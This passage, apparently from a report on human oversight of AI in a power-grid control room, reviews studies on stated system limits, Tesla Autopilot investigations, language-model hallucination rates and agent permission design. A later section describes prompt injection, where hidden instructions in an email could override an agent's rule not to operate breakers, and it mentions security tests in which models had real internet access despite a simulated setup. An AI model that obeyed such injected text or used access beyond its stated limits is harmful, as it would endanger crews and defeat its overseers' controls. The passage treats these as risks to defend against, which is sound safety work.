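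A note that the AI is probably wrong helps most when the person can supply the right answer. In the satellite task, people were about 90% accurate by themselves and caught the AI's errors without any notes. In the review task, unaided people scored 56%, little better than guessing. They could still have used the notes by reversing the AI's answers. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Evidently the participants didn't do this often enough to benefit. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes left people unsure whether to override the AI. A boundary statement should therefore tell operators what to do instead, as the utility's does when it specifies the older forecast and 1,000 MW of reserve.

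Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to an unexpected increase in how much people with notes relied on the AI for the other 20 items. This makes sense, since a list of weak spots implies that the AI is sound elsewhere. The effect is uncertain, though, because they report no significant difference on those items between people with notes and people who saw only the AI's answers. If it is real, it helps when the list is complete, but it would make operators slower to doubt the forecast on a mild day after an unreported data centre connects.

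Participants rated the AI's helpfulness and trustworthiness about the same with and without notes. A utility that surveyed its operators about trust could therefore miss a change in what they do.

Telling people where an AI fails is different from telling them how it works. Cabrera and colleagues note that earlier studies found explanations of an AI's individual answers can make people rely on it more, whether it is right or wrong. *From Use to Oversight* reports an experiment with 48 users of a writing assistant. Those who received a description of the assistant's structure understood it better but left more errors in their letters.

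Explanations can help if they show people when to use the AI. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), players of the strategy game StarCraft II could hand some of their units to an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. After studying explanations of its behaviour, they understood better when it would do well, and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, and some had badly wrong ideas about how its AI worked that were hard to correct. Experienced operators may likewise bring firm beliefs from an old forecaster to a new one.

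### Drivers who knew the limits

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but its sensors can't handle every situation. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the system. A third read a correct description, a third read an idealised one that left out the problems, and the rest read one that added problems that never occurred. All then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

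The drivers also had a secondary visual task. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a doctoral thesis that describes the experiment, treats a pause in this task as a sign that the driver expects trouble. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when approaching a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after the system had failed once. Their trust fell steadily, while correctly informed drivers came to trust the system more despite experiencing the same failures.

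This supports NERC's claim, because the stated limits changed what drivers did before anything went wrong. But drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered, and were already less alert to them on the second drive. In a follow-up on real roads, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times over two months. These drivers also tended to forget limits they hadn't encountered. The thesis recommends periodic reminders.

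The utility's operators will cross the temperature limits every winter and summer, so they are unlikely to forget them. The limit on new customers might not matter for years, and by then few operators may remember it. Reminders and drills are most useful for the conditions that operators encounter least often.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the threat but did not understand that they needed to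 act.

The result shows that knowing the limits and paying attention are not enough. Stating the limits may still have helped, since the abstract reports no group without instructions, and even more drivers might have crashed without them.

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) trained 96 people to expect either a more or a less capable steering system, and varied the system's real capability separately. On public roads, drivers who expected more of the system were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of its real capability. But during a surprise event on the test track, neither the training nor the system's capability affected how quickly drivers responded. Experience had more effect, as drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more after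 the surprise.

Some evidence suggests that knowing the limits does change what operators do. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

These studies suggest that stating a system's limits helps people prepare more than it helps them react within seconds. This should be useful in a control room, where operators can often see hours ahead that the system will leave its operating boundary. An operator who reads at 10:00 that the temperature will pass 32 °C at 15:00 is more like the driver who puts aside the side task than the driver who suddenly sees a stationary car. Stated limits would probably help less when an operator has only 60 seconds to veto an action.

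### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it at all times. It has become the main test of whether drivers follow written limits in everyday use. In 2016 a driver in Florida died while using Autopilot on a highway with cross traffic, against Tesla's guidance. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, recommended in 2017 that carmakers enforce the operating boundary as well as state it, by adding safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they are designed for.

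The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, was slower to find fault. It closed its first Autopilot investigation without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored the warnings could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

A second investigation began in 2021 and, according to The Washington Times (2024), reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA closed it in April 2024, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that drivers in dozens of crashes had at least five seconds to avoid the hazard but failed to brake or steer.

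In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA quotes the company's admission that the controls on its driver-assistance system "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, covered use outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls, and could eventually suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to stay responsible for the car.

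NHTSA then opened a query into whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, according to F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure how their drivers behave.

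The product's name may have weakened the effect of the written limits. NHTSA was concerned that "Autopilot" could mislead owners about what the system can do, according to CBT News' *NHTSA to investigate Tesla Autopilot recall over persistent safety issues*. Drivers see the name every day but may look at the manual only once. A utility that calls its program "AutoDispatch" could mislead its operators in the same way.

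In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a supervising driver. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes that this stage typically precedes a recall. The investigation concerns poor visibility. In some of the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system did not detect that its view had degraded, or alerted the driver too late to react. A driver could therefore have known that the system needs a clear view without knowing that it had lost one.

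The regulator is also investigating a June 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016. Accounts of Autopilot's part in the Texas crash conflict, and *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denies that Autopilot had any influence. It is too early to draw lessons from this crash.

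These investigations can't establish how much difference the written limits made, because they start from crashes and so leave out drivers who read the manual, stayed within its limits and arrived safely. But they show that many people will use a system outside its stated limits if it lets them.

### Stating a limit or enforcing it

Software can enforce a limit by not operating outside it. For example, a car could allow automatic steering only on mapped motorways. The utility's dispatch program could stop issuing orders by itself when the forecast temperature passes 32 °C. Enforcement doesn't depend on anyone's memory and still works during a busy shift, so it avoids the main weaknesses the driving studies found.

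But software can enforce a limit only if it can detect the relevant condition. The dispatch program can check the temperature, the change since yesterday and the calendar. It can't check for a new data centre that the connections desk forgot to report. Full Self-Driving had the same difficulty with visibility. Operators need a written statement that identifies the limits the software can't check. Otherwise they may assume that a program is inside its boundary because it is still running.

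When a system enforces a limit also matters. Refusing to start is usually safe because the person is still in control, but switching off midway hands control to someone who may have stopped paying attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with Tesla drivers, one of whom described the car switching Autopilot off because the driver had been on the phone or listening to music: "It just tells you to take over." Others switched it off by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. A lockout used as a penalty for inattention also puts the inattentive driver in control of the car. This is a good reason to enforce a limit at the start of a task where possible, and to follow the handover procedure where it isn't.

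An enforced limit also removes the operator's discretion. Suppose the forecast temperature reaches 33 °C for one hour on a Sunday, when the utility has 4,000 MW to spare. An experienced operator might sensibly keep using the forecaster. If the software blocks this, operators may look for ways around the limit, such as entering 31 °C by hand. The utility could instead make the fallback the default, let operators return to the forecaster if they give a reason, and review the reasons each month. If operators give the same good reason twenty times, the limit is probably too strict.

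Whether to enforce a limit or let operators override it depends on how quickly a mistake causes damage and how much damage it does. For re-energising a line where crews may be working, the utility should enforce the limit with no override. For an hourly forecast, a default that operators can change seems better. Operators still need the written statement in both cases, so that they understand why the program stopped and what they have to do next.

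If a vehicle has no driver, enforcement is the only way left to keep it within its operating limits. In September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opens an inquiry into how Tesla certified them. Passengers can't take over the driving, however well they understand the car's limits.

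### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments put grid operators in a control room with an AI system that was operating outside its boundary. Online workers labelling birds have no training, no colleagues and little at stake. Cabrera and colleagues point out that experts might notice failures more often and benefit less from the notes. Operators could also notice failures less often and benefit more, since someone who has seen two years of good forecasts has more reason to trust the next one than a worker who started using the AI ten minutes ago.

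Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, used a setting closer to a control room. Their AI recommended ways to keep a simulated power grid within its limits if a piece of equipment went out of service. The pilot had one participant and was meant to try out the method, so it can't show whether stated limits help. Its measures are still worth borrowing because they record how well the grid did, not just whether the operator agreed with the AI. They include the time taken to solve each problem, the number of changes the operator made to the grid, and how far equipment ended up outside its operating limits.

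The licensed nuclear crews described earlier kept good awareness with automation, but the fault in that experiment was in a valve rather than in the automation. The missing experiment would give half of a similar group a statement of the AI's operating boundaries, run the AI outside those boundaries while the plant worked normally, and compare the two halves.

Recent research only partly answers this question. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, found that incompatible mental models degraded the joint work of a three-member team of people and AI. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, still describes comparisons between different patterns of AI error as rare. A utility that wants to know whether its own statement works will have to measure the statement's effect.

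### Measuring it in one's own organisation

The aim is appropriate reliance, which *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) describes as following the AI's advice when it is correct and trusting one's own expertise when it isn't. A utility can measure this in a simulator, using cases where it already knows whether the forecast was right. It should not plant false forecasts in the live control room.

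A test should measure both how often operators override wrong forecasts and how often they override right ones. Either count alone is misleading, because an operator who rejects every forecast catches every error. The wrong forecasts planted in the test should also be rare. If every third forecast is bad, operators will soon be far more suspicious than they are at work.

Suppose the utility divides 20 operators at random into two groups of ten. One group gets the card with the four conditions, and the other gets only the forecaster's average accuracy. Over several sessions, each operator handles 100 forecasts, of which 84 are ordinary. An override here means switching to the fallback. The results might look like this:

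| Case | Overrides without the card | Overrides with the card |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the boundary, forecast wrong | 18 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Outside the boundary, forecast right | 20 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Inside the boundary, forecast wrong | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Inside the boundary, forecast right | 42 of 840 | 42 of 840 |

The card increases correct overrides outside the boundary from 30% to 75%. It also makes operators override more forecasts that would have been fine, and makes them less suspicious inside the boundary, as Cabrera and colleagues' results suggest it might.

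To find out whether the card is worth using, the utility has to apply the rates to a real year. Suppose large misses occur in 225 of its 900 hours outside the boundary and in another 40 hours inside it. With the card, operators would catch about 101 more misses outside and 6 fewer inside, a net gain of 95. They would also use the fallback for about 410 more hours. At $5,000 an hour, that is about $22,000 for each extra miss caught, far less than the cost of a miss if that is $500,000.

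These figures are less certain than they look, because six cases handled by one operator are not six independent tests. The utility should calculate a rate for each operator and compare the two sets of ten rates. It should also check whether each override led to a better result, and repeat the test after six months because drivers forgot limits they hadn't encountered.

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest comparing people's final decisions with those of a statistical method that combines human and AI judgements, to see whether people are making good use of the AI. The utility can more simply compare its operators' decisions with a fixed rule of always using the fallback outside the boundary and never inside it. In this example, the rule would catch all 225 misses outside and none of the 40 inside, while operators with the card would catch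 about 169 outside and 10 inside. The utility would do best to switch to the fallback automatically outside the boundary and leave operators free to override the forecaster inside it. That would catch about 235 misses, but it would also mean using the fallback in about 135 more hours when the forecast was right.

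## Language models and AI agents, whose limits are hard to list

Software can check the demand forecaster's limits because the forecaster takes the same few numerical inputs every hour. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and writes text in reply to requests, has no such short list. An operator might ask it to summarise last night's alarms, explain a procedure or name the breakers that isolate a line, and could word each request in hundreds of ways.

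The forecaster's engineers had 1,024 combinations of conditions to consider, whereas a 20-word request drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words can take 10⁶⁰ forms. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but nobody knows how to sort the sensible ones into groups so that the model does equally well on every request in a group.

The same request can also get different answers because, as CISA and its partners explain, engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) ran twelve models three times each on the same task. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed outright on another. The study concludes that these failures, more than differences in average accuracy, determined which models were usable.

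Three runs will often miss an occasional failure. If a model fails on one run in ten, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three succeed. Engineers would have to repeat the request 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. They can often reduce the model's randomness, which makes a test easier to repeat, but a small change in the request's wording may still change the answer.

### Failures in unexpected places

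The forecaster does badly on days that an experienced operator would also find hard, such as a freezing public holiday. Language models' failures have been harder to predict from what people find difficult. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4 from 2023. The questions covered sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical editing tasks such as rearranging a list. The researchers estimated how hard people would expect each question to be, asked it in 15 wordings, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

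The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so human judgement was some guide to where they would fail. But they also made errors on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", and got the answer right when the user wrote the same sum with a plus sign. Early models failed at nearly every sum, which made them in one sense more predictable, because nobody used them as calculators. The researchers found no level of difficulty at which errors were improbable, except that GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier science questions.

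The later models also declined to answer less often, and wrong answers replaced many of the refusals. Human checking did not make up for this, because participants missed enough errors that only easy sums and a wider range of anagrams looked like a safe operating area. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters. This suggests choosing tasks for a language model by how quickly the user could spot a wrong answer, instead of by how hard the question seems.

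Most of the participants were not experts, and the study left out models that use outside tools or work through a problem at length before answering, as many now do. Its error rates are therefore out of date, but its method of separating wrong answers from refusals is still useful.

Professionals also had trouble finding a language model's limits in their own field. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. About half of the consultants worked through 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4, developing ideas for a new shoe. Those with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

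The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using interviews and financial data. The researchers had chosen this task because it was beyond what GPT-4 could do well, though it looked like ordinary consulting work. Some consultants also received an overview of how to write requests for the model:

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument, out of 10 |
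|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and the overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The training may have made matters worse. The difference in correctness between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. But the trained group also spent less time on the task, which would fit with relying on the model more. A utility that teaches its operators how to get good output from a tool, but not where the tool fails, might make them overconfident.

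The last column should also make supervisors cautious. The graders, who did not know which brand was the right choice, preferred the AI-assisted arguments even among the wrong recommendations. A fluent shift report is therefore poor evidence that its analysis is sound.

The researchers picked a single task on which they expected GPT-4 to fail, so the result shows how much harm using it on such a task can do, but not how common such tasks are. A current model might well choose the right brand, and a boundary statement written in 2023 would then steer consultants away from good advice.

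### Whether a model can report its own limits

If nobody can list the questions a model will get wrong, the next best thing might be a model that declines to answer them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and engineering. The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

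hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none, on the questions it does not get right. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to the launch note, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

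A year later, leading models differ greatly. The lowest rate on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon both achieve at certain settings. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Suppose control room operators ask an assistant 1,000 questions a year and it knows the answers to 900. At a rate of 4%, it would answer 4 of the other 100 wrongly, so 99.6% of its answers would be right. At 59%, it would answer 59 wrongly, and only 93.8% would be right. Operators would get 900 correct answers either way, but with the first assistant they would more often learn when to take a question elsewhere.

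A low rate does not by itself make a model the better choice, since a model that refused every question would score zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on the test. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, then about 12% of its answers are wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

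Whether to prefer such a model depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. An invented model for comparison gets 50 questions in 100 right, gets 2 wrong, and declines 48. If operators spend 5 minutes looking up each declined question and lose 2 hours on average to each wrong answer, they lose 1,485 minutes per 100 questions with the more knowledgeable model (12 × 120 + 9 × 5) and 480 with the cautious one. If they lose 15 minutes to each wrong answer, the totals are 225 and 270 minutes, and the more knowledgeable model is slightly better. The break-even point is about 20 minutes per wrong answer.

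The rate can also change with the version and the settings. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is for medium effort, whereas Artificial Analysis reported 11% for high effort in October. The firm revised its questions that month, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Still, a boundary statement for a language model should give both the version number and the effort setting.

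All these figures concern facts that a model recalls from its training. They are little evidence of whether it would notice an error in its own switching plan, and none of the questions are about a particular utility's breakers. The utility could write its own test with 100 questions that its documents don't answer, including some about equipment that doesn't exist. An assistant that invents answers to 20 of them needs a different prompt, a different model or a narrower job. Even if it declines all 100, its true rate of invented answers on such questions could still be as high as about 3%.

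### Predicting success from what a task demands

Another approach leaves the judgement to something outside the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to predict whether a model will succeed at a request from how much the request demands of it. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual the question is.
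2. The model under test answers thousands of rated questions, which shows how its success falls as each demand rises.
3. A separate program learns from these results to turn the ratings of a new question into a probability of success. It also uses a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

One model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model gets 90.5% of that set right. On a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5, it gets 13.3%. Both sets are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so an operator told only that the model is "good at mathematics" could expect similar results on both.

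This could lead to a new form of operating boundary that sets limits on demands instead of temperatures and dates. Software would rate each request before the assistant answered it. The researchers mention "safety operating areas" and rules for rejecting requests as possible uses. An operator could not apply 18 scales during a shift, but would only need to see the result, such as "outside tested limits, ask the protection engineer".

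The researchers tested the predictions on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The table gives the AUC, the measure used in the sepsis studies, and the calibration error, which is the typical gap between the predicted and actual rates of success:

| Questions the method had to predict | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks it had learned from | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
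| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The ratings are clearly better than average accuracy, the figure most vendors quote, which gives an AUC of 0.5 because it assigns every question the same chance of success. On new benchmarks, the ratings also beat the 0.69 scored by a language model that the researchers had trained to predict success directly from the text.

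But the predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar, which is when a boundary matters most. A gap of 4 points is also large when the success rate is high. If the method predicts 97% success and the true figure is 93%, the assistant fails more than twice as often as the utility expects.

The drop was greatest for models that reason at length. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the AUC for OpenAI's o1 falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for the older GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Models have improved a lot since o1, so the collection would need much harder questions today. The study also covered only text, and the researchers expect that agent tasks may need better grading methods.

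A buyer could easily misread the scores. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports about 88% "accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that were correct.

An ability score of 4 means that the model succeeds on half of the questions at level 4, a success rate that no control room would accept at its operating limit. In an invented example, the success rate is 99% at about level 1, 95% at level 2, 82% at level 3 and 50% at level 4. To get 99%, the utility would have to set its limit at about level 1, three levels below the ability score, and check that the model achieves that rate on such easy requests.

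### From limiting inputs to limiting actions

CISA and its partners define AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and start actions by itself. An agent might look up a procedure, run a calculation, write a file and send a message, choosing each step based on the last. If it performed each step correctly 99% of the time and never corrected its mistakes, it would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Agents correct some of their own errors, but nobody can list in advance all the situations that 100 steps might lead to.

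The actions are much easier to list. An agent can affect the world only through the tools and accounts that someone gives it, so its operating boundary can specify:

- which tools it may use;
- which data it may read, and where it may write;
- how much money, computing time or equipment capacity it may commit;
- which steps people can't undo, and who has to approve them.

Software outside the model should enforce these limits. If the agent's instructions say "never operate a breaker", other text that the model reads can override them. In a prompt injection attack, which CISA and its partners list among the risks of AI in industrial systems, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email from a supposed contractor. An agent without a password for the breaker controls can't operate them directly, whatever the email contains.

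An agent's actual connections also have to match the written limits. In security tests that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the models' instructions described a simulation, but the models had access to the internet. A utility can check for a mismatch by logging in with the agent's account and trying every forbidden action, and it should repeat the check after each change to the network.

Limits on single actions can still allow harmful combinations of actions. An agent allowed to read confidential grid maps and to send email can leak the maps without exceeding either permission. The person who approves the permissions should therefore check them in pairs, starting with pairs that combine access to sensitive data with a way to send it out.

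It is best to require approval only for the few steps that spend money, send something outside the organisation or can't be undone, because people who must approve every step soon do it out of habit. An agent preparing an outage report might take 200 steps, of which perhaps four need approval. The approval request should show the exact message the agent will send or command it will run, since the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as the action.

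### An assistant that can read and draft but not switch

Language-model tools for grid control rooms are already in development. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) present eGridGPT, a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory project to support operators' decisions. They also discuss using generative AI to connect alarms with the actions an operator could take, and call for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight.

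The invented utility could start with an assistant that has these permissions:

| Action | Permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read procedures, alarm logs and the state of the grid | Allowed | A read-only account on a copy of the data |
| Draft switching orders and shift reports | Allowed | It can write only to a drafts folder |
| Send a message to a crew or another utility | An operator approves the exact text | The mail system holds the message until then |
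| Use paid computing | Up to $50 a day | The account stops at the limit |
| Change alarm settings or delete records | Forbidden | It has no permission to write to those systems |
| Switch equipment | Forbidden | It has no password for the control system and no network route to it |

Suppose a repair crew needs line 12 dead by 16:00. At 14:10 the operator asks the assistant for a switching order. The assistant reads the procedure and the latest state of the breakers, then drafts nine steps, each with the relevant paragraph of the procedure beside it. Step 4 names breaker 241 instead of 214.

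A program with no AI in it checks the draft against a model of the grid. It rejects step 4 because breaker 241 isn't on line 12, and the assistant corrects the number. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. The operator then reads the whole order, and a second operator reviews it as they would a handwritten one. The first operator carries it out on a control system that the assistant can't access.

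The program cannot detect when a valid order names the wrong line. If the crew is actually at line 21, only someone who phones them will find out. The procedure should therefore require that call, even when the draft has passed every automatic check.

The assistant can't operate a breaker, but its mistakes can still affect one if an operator follows a faulty draft. If 2% of its 1,000 drafts a year contain a serious error and a checking program catches 16 of those 20, four bad drafts remain among the 984 that reach an operator. An operator who reads carefully and catches three lets one through a year, while one who has stopped reading lets through all four. The utility should compare these numbers with its record for handwritten orders. If operators used to make two serious errors a year, the assistant helps when they read its drafts carefully and does harm when they stop reading.

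### Safety decisions and the case for wider use

CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions in systems that control physical equipment. By safety they mean physical safety, such as whether a dam or a chemical process could hurt someone. They place language models mostly in business networks, where the models might work on data exported from the control systems. Predictive machine learning, such as the demand forecaster, is more common at the levels closer to the equipment.

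Under this advice, the assistant may draft the order for line 12, but it must not decide that the line is dead and the crew can touch it. People make that decision, relying on test instruments and on interlocks, which physically or electrically block dangerous operations.

There is a reasonable case for going further as models improve. The guidance dates from December 2025, a month after a test on which nearly all models were wrong more often than right. The best model now gets 79% right on a version of that test from which Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

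Keeping a model out of the control room has disadvantages too. In August 2003, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed a neighbouring utility's call about a line because no alarm had sounded. An assistant with read-only access to the call notes, alarm log and breaker data might have pointed out that the records were inconsistent.

Safety decisions, however, require evidence about rare failures, so higher average accuracy is not enough to justify them. To show that an assistant makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 orders, the utility would need about 30,000 independent orders without such an error. At 1,000 orders a year that would take 30 years, and the vendor will probably replace the model many times before then. Simulation can produce that many orders much faster, but it covers only the situations and wordings that someone has thought to include.

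A utility can widen an assistant's authority sooner where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If 300 shift reports in a row contain no serious error, the serious error rate is probably below 1%, which may be good enough to let the assistant file routine reports without approval. It could next acknowledge low-priority alarms, as long as operators can see which ones it has acknowledged and restore them. Permission to switch equipment should come last, and only for operations in which the interlocks would block a dangerous command regardless of who issued it.
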